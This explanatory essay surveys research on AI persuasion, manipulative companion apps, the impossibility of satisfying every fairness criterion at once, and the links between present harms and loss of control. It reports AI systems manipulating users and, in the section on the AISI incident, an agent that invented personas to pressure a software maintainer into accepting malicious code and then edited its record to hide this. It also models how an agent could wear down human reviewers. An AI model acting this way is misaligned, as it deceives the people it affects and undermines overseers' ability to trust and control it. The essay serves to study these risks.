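Campaigns could use the same methods to change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this. In them, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them on a political issue. The participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers also used another AI model to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

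To make models more persuasive, the researchers trained a scoring model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the highest-scoring one. RLHF uses a similar score, but it predicts approval instead of persuasion. With this method, a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop moved opinions by about 9 points instead of 6, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Across the small Llama model and a much larger one, the method added 2.3 points of persuasion and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

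The developers' own training could have a larger effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was about 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Telling models to use facts and evidence also raised their average persuasive effect, from 8.3 to 10.6 points. But with this instruction, only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

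An operator probably doesn't have to accept falsehoods to get a persuasive model. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Another kind of training, in which the Llama models imitated successful conversations, raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without making them less persuasive. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making many claims quickly. A campaign with better control over its model could therefore remove many of the false claims and still persuade people. That would reduce misinformation, but the campaign could still manipulate voters by hiding who was speaking or by leaving out every fact on the other side.

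Asking for facts does not always make a model more persuasive, however. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same kind of instruction on newer models. In its second experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 20.4% of participants with a plain instruction to persuade and only 11.0% with the instruction to use information, relative to people who had no such conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were somewhat more persuasive with the instruction to use information.

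Hackenburg and colleagues found that more than a third of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained a month later. But they doubt that people outside a paid survey will sit through long political arguments with a chatbot. Their results show what a campaign could achieve with willing listeners, but there may not be many of them.

### Companion apps that don't want users to leave

People use companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai for friendship, romance or emotional support, and they often say goodbye before they leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) investigated how six popular apps responded. In 1,200 conversations across the apps, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged a few messages with a companion and then said goodbye. In 37% of cases, the companion used one of six manipulative tactics, such as making the user feel guilty for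 leaving or promising to reveal something before the user left.

The researchers then tested these tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. Manipulative replies increased engagement after people said goodbye, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment.

Companies have a motive for such replies because they earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, and longer conversations usually earn them more. But the audit shows only what the companions wrote, not why. A company may have asked for these replies, or a model may have learned them from training that rewarded long conversations.

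In a final experiment, the tactics also made people more likely to say they would abandon the app or criticise it to others, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive. This gives companies some reason to avoid such replies. A company with crude control might have to keep or remove them all, while with finer control it could drop "Please don't leave" and keep "Before you go, there's something I want to tell you". Its customers would probably complain less, but the company would still be using their curiosity to override their decision to leave.

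### How many operators would have to be manipulators?

An experiment with Google's Gemini 3 Pro provides numbers for the formula H(c) = U(c) + D(c), in which better control c lowers unintended harm U and may raise deliberate harm D. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK, the US and India discuss public policy, finance or health with the model. In one condition, Gemini had hidden instructions to use manipulative tactics to reach a secret goal. In another, it had the secret goal but was told not to deceive people or invent information. The researchers used another model to check replies in the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of these replies when Gemini was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not.

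As a rough approximation, treat the 8.8% as unintended manipulation and the 30.3% as what a manipulative operator gets today. If a share p of all replies comes from manipulative operators, the number of manipulative replies in every 1,000 is

H = 88(1 − p) + 303p

where the first term is U and the second is D. Now assume, as in the earlier illustration, that better control halves U and raises D by a quarter. If manipulators run a tenth of the conversations, H falls from about 110 to 77. If they run half, it rises from about 196 to 211. The two effects cancel out when p is about 37%. But if better control doubled D instead, they would cancel out at about 13%.

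The real threshold could be lower because most honest operators don't give a model a secret goal, so their models probably manipulate people less than 8.8% of the time. Better control would then remove less unintended manipulation, and fewer bad operators would be enough to outweigh that benefit. The threshold could also be higher because manipulative replies don't always work. In the policy conversations, Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasive success between the two sets of instructions. In the finance conversations, orders to manipulate did strengthen people's existing beliefs more often. Counting replies may therefore exaggerate how much more harm better control lets a manipulator do, at least in politics.

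The calculation also gives every operator equal weight, but a single government that controls the only permitted chatbot in a large country could outweigh thousands of honest firms.

### Can developers train models to refuse?

Defenders of alignment work can reply that a model aligned with a responsible developer will refuse a harmful user. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) gives the example of an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained only to be as helpful as possible. When a tester pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow down AI, the model suggested assassinating named leading figures in the field. OpenAI then trained the model to be more harmless before releasing it, so in this case the developer's greater control reduced harm by users.

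This reply is weaker for political persuasion. Chen and colleagues asked seven recent models to argue for or against either a higher minimum wage or lower tuition fees for illegal immigrants. The models agreed to do so in every conversation of the first experiment and in all but one of the second. Trying to change someone's mind about the minimum wage is a normal part of politics, so this isn't necessarily a failure of safety training. But a foreign government could make the same request through thousands of fake accounts, and no single conversation would look harmful enough to refuse.

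The reply fails when the operator is the manipulator, because the operator decides what the model refuses. China's lists of forbidden prompts are a form of refusal training. A developer could, in principle, train a model to refuse even the developer's own harmful requests, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that GPT-4 did this to some extent. But the next owner could train the model to stop refusing. To prevent that, the model would have to resist retraining, which is a central fear of people who worry about loss of control. If developers keep the model correctable, they have to rely on something outside it to restrain its owner.

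### Robustness and governance

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put more hope in robustness and governance, which can limit misuse without giving anyone finer control over a model's goals. A robust model is harder to jailbreak, so a fraudster has more trouble getting it to write scam messages. However, robustness also protects whatever rules the operator has chosen, including a censor's, which makes misuse by operators harder to escape. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann discuss the view that jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance", like the VPNs people use to get around internet censorship. A Chinese student asking a censored model what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 may depend on the same weakness as the fraudster.

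Governance can constrain an AI's operator. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use the term "uniform improvements" for measures that reduce either the risk of a takeover or the risk of misuse without increasing the other. Their examples include slowing the race between developers, requiring independent risk assessments before release and clarifying who is liable for harm. An outside assessor with access to Grok's system prompt could have spotted a new political instruction before users did. A company that might have to pay damages for emotionally pressuring users would have a reason to check whether its app does so.

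But some measures reduce some risks and increase others. Publishing the parameters of powerful models lets independent researchers study them and reduces the power a few companies have over everyone else. It also lets malicious users retrain the models as they like. Guest and colleagues cite a case in which removing most of a model's safety training took only hundreds of dollars and ordinary computers.

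Governance also works poorly when the government is the manipulator. A law that requires independent assessments will not restrain the officials who choose the assessors. Ball and Hackemann therefore also recommend competition between many models, education for users, and tests for censorship that outsiders can run without the operator's help. A government can ban competing models, but it can't easily stop researchers abroad from testing its own model if the public can use that model over the internet.

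### Choosing which alignment work to fund

Guest and colleagues accept that alignment work can do harm and conclude that funders should choose it more carefully. Companies already have a commercial reason to make models more useful, so governments and foundations should prefer projects that greatly reduce large-scale accidents or misuse relative to how much they add to usefulness. Possible examples are research on making AI honest, on detecting when a system behaves in unfamiliar ways, and on models that researchers deliberately misalign in order to study them. Experts disagree about which projects qualify, so Guest and colleagues want funders to seek outside criticism before committing money.

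They also identify the limit of this approach, which they call the "bad principal problem". The principal is whoever a system is aligned with, and if that person wants to misuse the system, alignment helps them. Their main remedy is to keep powerful systems away from malicious people. Governments could deny them licences and large clusters of computers, and developers could protect their models from theft. This might stop a terrorist group, but not a hostile state with its own computers. It would probably not stop a companion app from manipulating its users either, since regulators do not normally treat a company as malicious for wanting to keep its customers.

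When the company operating a model is manipulating its users, it matters who can use the results of alignment research. A training method that makes models more honest will help only the customers of companies that adopt it, and a manipulative company has no reason to do so. But outsiders can run some tests without the company's consent. De Freitas and colleagues needed only access to the apps and a language model to play the user.

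## Why can bias remain in a system that is fully under control?

A well-controlled system can also cause harm that nobody wants. Suppose a court wants to treat defendants fairly and has a model that does exactly what it is told. The court still has to tell the model what counts as fair. People disagree about that, and some of the most common definitions contradict each other, so no model can satisfy them all.

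### A dispute over a risk score

Some American courts use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica concluded that one such tool, COMPAS, was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of Black and white defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend.

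Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined the records of 6,150 defendants and confirmed both findings. She then showed that if a rating means the same thing for two groups that reoffend at different rates, the tool must make unequal errors. Her proof uses four quantities, each measured within one group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged (high-risk) people who reoffend.
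- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool does not flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of false flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

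FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but p is not, FPR has to differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. Here is an invented example in which PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
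| False positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |

A member of group A who will never reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. The court could order the model to equalize these rates by flagging another 120 harmless people in group B. But then only half of the flagged people in B would reoffend, compared with 80% in A, so a flag would no longer mean the same thing in both groups. Alternatively, the court could allow only 25 false flags in group A, but to keep PPV at 0.8, the model could then flag only 100 of A's reoffenders and would miss the other 400. A perfectly obedient model would carry out either order, but the court would still have to choose.

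In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were equal for both groups, the formula would give a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The real gap was larger, mainly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

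The base rates themselves may be unfair. Courts usually know only whether someone was arrested again, not whether they committed another crime. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, a model that predicts arrests perfectly will reproduce the police's bias.

### Can better predictions or better data remove the conflict?

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a flag. They considered three conditions. The scores should be calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people in each group with a score of 30% reoffend. The average score of people who reoffend, y, should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who do not, x.

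The core of the proof is short. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate:

p = p·y + (1 − p)·x, and therefore p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x

If two groups have the same x and y but different base rates, this can hold for both only when x is 0 and y is 1, meaning the tool predicts everyone's future perfectly. So all three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. If the conditions are relaxed slightly, the base rates must still be nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so replacing the software with a human judge would not avoid the problem.

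More accurate predictions reduce the conflict. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that, for models whose scores are calibrated overall, any adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged only exchanges one kind of unfairness for another, while greater accuracy reduces the total. A more capable model might therefore be fairer by several measures at once, whether or not it was easier to control. Some conflict would still remain, because nobody can predict perfectly who will commit a crime next year.

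Another idea is to equalise the base rates in the training data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a hiring study that tried this. By the usual measures, the groups then appeared to have reached parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from an audit study. Adding more measures would not solve this problem, since *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify that a model is fair. Approximate fairness is possible, but the more the base rates differ, the more it reduces predictive power.

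The paired tests that revealed hidden bias in hiring and lending use another standard, that two people who differ only in name or religion should get the same answer. Almost everyone would accept that standard, and better control can help meet it. But real groups of applicants also differ in income, schooling and work history, so a lending model could pass every paired test and still wrongly reject reliable borrowers in one group more often than in another.

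General-purpose models make it even harder to choose a standard because they have so many uses. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) discuss whether half the search results for "CEO" should show women or whether the results should match the share of women among CEOs where the user lives. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of people of varied race and gender even for historical settings where nearly everyone was a white man. Variety that might have suited a careers brochure was wrong for a history book. Anthis and colleagues conclude that nobody can make a general-purpose model fair in the strict sense across all its uses, though developers can test it for particular ones.

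### Alignment with an operator and alignment with society

The standard an operator chooses may not be good for other people. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues society's goals and takes into account everyone it affects.

In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Ted builds a program to screen CVs. He leaves race out of the data to avoid bias, but the program infers it from names, addresses and colleges and makes biased decisions anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment because Ted wanted the opposite, and better control would help him. In another example, Mark builds a model that maximises engagement on a social network, and it also increases political polarisation. In one version of this example, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation, and in the other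 he finds out and changes nothing. The model and the harm are the same in both versions, but better control would reduce the harm only in the first.

Discrimination can persist without malice. Korinek and Balwit treat it as an externality, a harm to people who never agreed to it and are not compensated. A firm whose program ranks mothers' CVs too low may still fill every vacancy with competent people, and it may never hear about the women it rejected.

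Society's goals are not always clear either. Suppose three council members rank three standards for a lending model: equal false positive rates (F), equal predictive values (V) and equal approval rates (A). One ranks them F, V, A; another V, A, F; and the third A, F, V. Majorities then prefer F to V, V to A, and A to F, so no standard wins. The French philosopher Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, under fairly modest conditions, no method of combining people's rankings can rule out such problems unless it lets one person decide everything.

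People who disagree about many choices may still agree, or almost agree, that some are unacceptable, such as actively discriminating against minorities, so Korinek and Balwit do not conclude that social alignment is hopeless. Governments often turn such agreement into rights. But a right against discrimination may not determine whether a court should equalise false positive rates or predictive values, so a legislature or judge still has to decide.

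### Asking more people what the model should do

Some alignment researchers are trying to learn values from a wider range of people, and one argument for doing so comes from AI safety itself. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, report a talk by Dylan Hadfield-Menell. He and Simon Zhuang had proved that optimising an incomplete measure of someone's goals can eventually make that person much worse off, because the system raises its score by sacrificing what the measure leaves out. Hadfield-Menell pointed out that the same mathematics applies if the measure leaves out people instead of goals, so the excluded people would end up worse off than before. The proof assumes that the goals are independent, and some listeners doubted that it describes real systems well.

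Two projects tried to include more people in writing rules for models. In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a model and vote on them. They trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's own. The two performed equally well, but the model trained on the public's rules was slightly less biased on BBQ, a test that misses much hidden bias. In STELA, Google DeepMind researchers held focus groups with women, African Americans, Southeast Asian Americans and Latinos in the United States. The resulting rules differed in important ways from those developers had written.

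These methods give a company better information about what people want, but they don't determine whose wishes should prevail. At the workshop, some participants worried that keeping only rules with broad support would favour the majority, and others asked whether an AI developer should run such a process at all.

### Harm that depends on how people use the system

Two agencies can use the same model and do very different amounts of harm. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives flagged defendants longer sentences. Among people who would not reoffend, the average sentence in group A exceeds that in group B by the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. In the earlier example, if a flag adds 12 months, the gap is 12 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 1.8 months. If a flag leads to job training instead, the same errors give group A more help.

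Harm also depends on whether people can appeal. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes MIDAS, a system in Michigan that falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. A quick appeal might have helped him, but accusing every ethnic group at the same rate would not have. The research institute Data & Society (2024) recommends that governments require a way to appeal to a human when such systems fail, and that they ban AI from some decisions, however accurate it is.

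Raji and colleagues argue that people often debate the ethics of a system before asking whether it works. Audits of hiring software, for example, often check the four-fifths rule from American employment law, which treats it as evidence of discrimination if a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most favoured group's. They rarely check whether the software can identify good employees. A program that chose applicants at random would usually pass such an audit if enough people applied. Some tasks, such as judging from a photograph whether someone is a criminal, are impossible for any model, so there is no fair way to use a program built for them.

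In 2022, Raji and colleagues also called fears of losing control of AI extremely premature, because those fears assumed that the industry could get AI to carry out any clearly stated objective. That part of their argument is much less convincing now that AI agents have broken into a company's servers. But the abilities of the best agents don't show that the software in a particular welfare office works.

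Valenzuela and Harding report that the philosopher Seth Lazar thinks the best hope for setting goals such as safety is to combine technical work with an equally serious study of incentives and power. Researchers call this a sociotechnical approach. For MIDAS, it would include asking why the state could take two years to correct an error while the accused person suffered the consequences.

### What control can do for an operator who wants fairness

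Control is still useful against bias. When an operator wants to meet a stated standard, someone has to measure whether the system meets it and correct the system if it doesn't. Amsterdam attempted this with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city wanted different groups to bear an equal burden of wrongful investigations, and it kept gender, nationality and age out of the model.

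The first version was still nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city's data scientists changed how much weight the model gave to different training examples, and in tests it then wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Bias returned, but now Dutch nationals and women were more likely to be wrongly flagged. The model also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than human caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city stopped the pilot that November.

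The audits were useful because they revealed the problem before the city relied on the model. By contrast, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that Rotterdam had not tested whether its own model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and that France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

A complaint about Smart Check was about control if it would disappear in a version that always did what the officials wanted. The bias in the pilot would disappear, since they wanted equal rates of wrongful investigation. A complaint from Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, would only partly disappear. He warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postal codes. Engineers can test for any combination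 of characteristics that someone names if they have enough data, but someone has to decide which combinations matter.

The city's Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients, objected mainly to the city using an algorithm to look for fraud. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and the council thought that searching for them this way was disproportionate and affected citizens' fundamental rights. No improvement to the model could answer that objection. Elected politicians and the courts should decide whether to screen poor people for fraud with an algorithm.

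Stopping the pilot did not make the process fair. The city had also examined its caseworkers' decisions and found that the caseworkers, too, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other people. It went back to relying on the caseworkers and promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed that report several times.

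## Does reducing manipulation and misinformation help prevent loss of control?

Work on present harms such as manipulation could help prevent loss of control. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023) considered it extremely unlikely that a superintelligence, an AI better than people at almost any intellectual task, would wipe out humanity. They also discussed the worry that such a system might manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. They argued that the obvious defence was to tackle the manipulation people already face, by teaching AI literacy and developing protective software, much as organisations do against phishing emails.

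### Manipulating the people who check

Most safeguards on AI depend at some point on a person who reads an agent's logs, approves its code or decides whether to switch it off. A system that can persuade that person doesn't need to defeat the technical safeguards.

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that an AI agent had tried something similar on a real person. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had run simulated hacking challenges 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in one of its 35 runs.

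In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

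Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI thinks it deceived people because it was trying to complete its task. But AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge legitimately, although it also misbehaved in runs where a legitimate solution was possible. AISI doesn't yet know how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The incident is good evidence that a model can turn to manipulation unprompted, but it doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

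The maintainer was not the agent's supervisor, but they had a supervisor's problem, which was whether to trust work from a system that had a reason to mislead them. Better resistance to manipulation would help in both cases. How much it helps depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose an agent approaches one reviewer after another, or the same reviewer under new names, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. The chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

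1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose that q is 10% and that training the reviewers would halve it. Suppose also that the developer could set up an alarm system, so that half of all failed attempts get the agent shut down. However often the agent tries, its chance of success then can't exceed

q / (q + (1 − q)/2)

This gives the following chances of success. (The numbers are inventions.)

| | Neither measure | Training only | Alarms only | Both |
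|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 attempts | 65% | 40% | 18% | 10% |
| 100 attempts | almost 100% | 99% | 18% | 10% |

If the agent gives up after ten attempts, training and alarms partly substitute for each other. If it makes a hundred, training alone is almost useless, but training combined with alarms roughly halves the remaining chance. In that case, resistance to manipulation and the ability to stop an agent are complements in the economic sense. The AISI agent did consider continuing under a new identity, but the institute's security monitoring had detected unusual data transfers, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

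### How persuasive are AI systems?

The value of q depends partly on how persuasive a system is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. The researchers measured changes of opinion on a 100-point scale, as in Hackenburg's earlier experiments, and did not tell participants whether their partner was human. The table shows how many points the human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, and how many more points the AI systems moved it.

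| Human persuaders | Effect of humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research beforehand and could win up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a professional canvasser.

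The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and were only as persuasive as debaters given extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether they felt the partner had made things up.

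Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is fairly reassuring about elections but less so about oversight, because an auditor who approves a dangerous system can't undo the damage by changing her mind months later.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that misaligned systems could sway their auditors but did not test it. Auditors would know they were dealing with an AI, and they could check its logs and consult colleagues. The debate experiments are closer to an auditor's task, and in them a lone AI adviser talked many judges out of the right answer. There is therefore strong evidence that AI can out-persuade people, but only weak evidence that this extends to well-prepared auditors.

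Even so, one practical lesson could transfer. A laboratory could limit how much and how fast an agent can write to the people who approve its work. A firm that wanted its chatbot to be less overwhelming could set the same limits on what it writes to customers.

### When people cannot tell what is true

Voters, journalists and courts, like auditors, help oversee AI by influencing how much power it gets. They can hardly do this well if they don't know what AI systems are doing. Two theories describe how such weaknesses in oversight could end in catastrophe.

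Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes. In a decisive catastrophe, a superintelligence suddenly destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In an accumulative one, smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes irreversible collapse. She illustrates the second type with a thought experiment set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Attackers exploit insecure household devices, surveillance discourages people from speaking freely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts off the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided and distrustful to restore order, governments are too busy with domestic problems to coordinate,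 and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In this story, manipulation helps prevent society from recovering after the blackout, but doesn't cause the blackout. The story also involves no loss of control in the strict sense, because the world can collapse without any AI system escaping human control. If the theory is right, less manipulation would make a catastrophe less likely, but not necessarily loss of control.

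Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere, but not that the damage would be irreversible. She calls for computer simulations to test the theory but does not offer any.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes something closer to passive loss of control. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people to work, buy goods, pay taxes, serve as soldiers and spread ideas. If AI takes over these roles, people lose much of their influence, and AI systems may pursue profitable but harmful goals more effectively than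 people did. Trouble in one system then spreads to the others. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can use its wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Eventually people may be unable to influence what happens to them.

Manipulation matters most in the part of the argument about culture. So far, communities that adopted very destructive ideologies have tended to fail, and the ideologies have disappeared with them. AI systems that create and spread ideas could remove this natural limit. They could also find and exploit people's psychological weaknesses much faster than societies learn to resist.

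The evidence is uneven across the steps that lead from misinformation to disempowerment or collapse:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI changes what people believe | Strong for paid participants in text conversations, though most of the effect faded within months |
| People fail to notice AI's false claims | Direct, from the same conversations |
| False and manipulative material ruins public debate | Mostly argument; AI's known share of misleading content on social media is small |
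| A misinformed public fails to restrain powerful interests | Historical parallels, such as the tobacco industry's campaigns |
| Institutions that need people less also serve them less | Parallels with states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes |
| People cannot reverse the result | Argument and a thought experiment only |

The evidence is therefore best for the steps furthest from loss of control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both theories, also points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If manipulation alarmed people enough that they slowed that progress, the later steps might not follow.

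Some remedies for misinformation could make disempowerment worse. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a government with the power to protect its citizens from AI propaganda also gains power over how they understand the world. If AI has made the government less dependent on its citizens, the government has less reason to use this power in their interest. It would therefore be safer for an independent press to expose false claims than for a ministry to delete them.

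### Manipulation as practice for harder problems

Manipulation is much easier to study than loss of control. Researchers can change a model, let it talk to several thousand people and measure whether it manipulates them less, but they can't repeatedly lose control of a superintelligence to find out which precautions work. Learning to measure and correct manipulation may better prepare them for rarer and more dangerous faults. Kasirzadeh expects methods to carry over in this way, and gives the example of interpretability, which researchers first used to make models understandable for social reasons and now also use against existential risks.

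Google DeepMind has developed a way to test for manipulation, and in September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how the company deals with severe risks (Google DeepMind, 2025). The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could do severe harm unless the company takes extra precautions. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the level for manipulation covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company added this level to address emerging risks early, on the basis of evidence.

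Google DeepMind (2026), which still calls this threshold exploratory, describes a test in which researchers record people's opinions and then randomly assign each person to a model instructed to manipulate, a model without such instructions or a comparison without AI. Afterwards, they measure opinions again, along with behaviour. They study both efficacy (how well manipulation works) and propensity (how readily a model attempts it). Akbulut and colleagues found in their policy conversations that a model can attempt manipulation more often without persuading people any better.

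A developer could use almost the same design to test whether an agent would manipulate its supervisors. The participant would be an engineer who has to approve the agent's work, and the agent would have an incentive to get that approval. But Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation under misuse and covers misalignment separately. This was still true of version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The manipulation threshold therefore covers people who use a model to manipulate others, but not a model that manipulates people for its own ends.

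OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the categories tracked under its Preparedness Framework. The original 2023 version had tracked persuasion alongside dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. The company said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse such as influence operations. This approach is reasonable if the manipulators are customers, but restricting customers and investigating their accounts would not reveal whether a model could persuade one of OpenAI's own engineers to approve unsafe code.

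Ordinary use could provide even more feedback than experiments. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies real conversations with language models and uses a scale to rate how much an AI limits a user's ability to perceive the world accurately. A conversation gets the lowest rating if the AI gives accurate information, corrects mistakes and acknowledges uncertainty. Kulveit and colleagues also want developers to monitor how deployed systems influence their users, so the same measurements could help both people worried about misinformation and those worried about disempowerment.

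### Does the benefit run only one way?

Some people who want to halt the development of advanced AI think that solving the control problem would also solve many present harms, but that fixing those harms would not solve the control problem. They argue that a superhuman system that served human interests would not manipulate people, while a system that has stopped manipulating people in ways they notice might still have dangerous goals. They also worry that fixing visible faults may not work for more capable systems, may hide a deeper fault, and may make it look safe to build the next model.

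The first concern, about more capable systems, is a serious problem for the proposal by Richards and colleagues to teach people to resist manipulation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. This is only indirect evidence, because AI literacy is different from knowledge of an issue, but it suggests that education alone won't be enough. Limiting the systems to human length and speed had a much larger effect, though it only brought them down to the level of some of the best debaters in the world. A more capable system might be more persuasive under the same limits by choosing its 12 claims better.

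Developers also have good reason to worry that safety training will hide a deeper fault. When Williams and colleagues gave manipulative chatbots extra safety training, the chatbots looked better on tests but were not much less manipulative. This weakens the hope that correcting present harms will produce remedies for loss of control. But it also shows why practising on present harms is useful, because it is better to discover that a remedy fails in tests with simulated users than in an agent that runs a power grid.

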